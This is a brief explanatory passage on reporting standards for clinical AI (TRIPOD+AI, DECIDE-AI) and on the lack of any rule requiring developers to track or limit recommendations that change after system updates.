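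Reporting standards cover what researchers should publish, not how well a system must perform. TRIPOD+AI applies to studies of prediction models and lists details to report, such as the type of model, the training data, calibration and the method of validation. DECIDE-AI applies to early studies of AI decision support in live clinical use. *RISED* notes that neither sets a numerical threshold that a system must meet before an early live study begins.

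None of these laws, guidance documents or reporting standards specifically requires a developer to count changed recommendations case by case or keep them below a limit. A manufacturer could still include such a limit in its change control plan, and a hospital could make one a condition of purchase and reserve the right to retest the system after each update.
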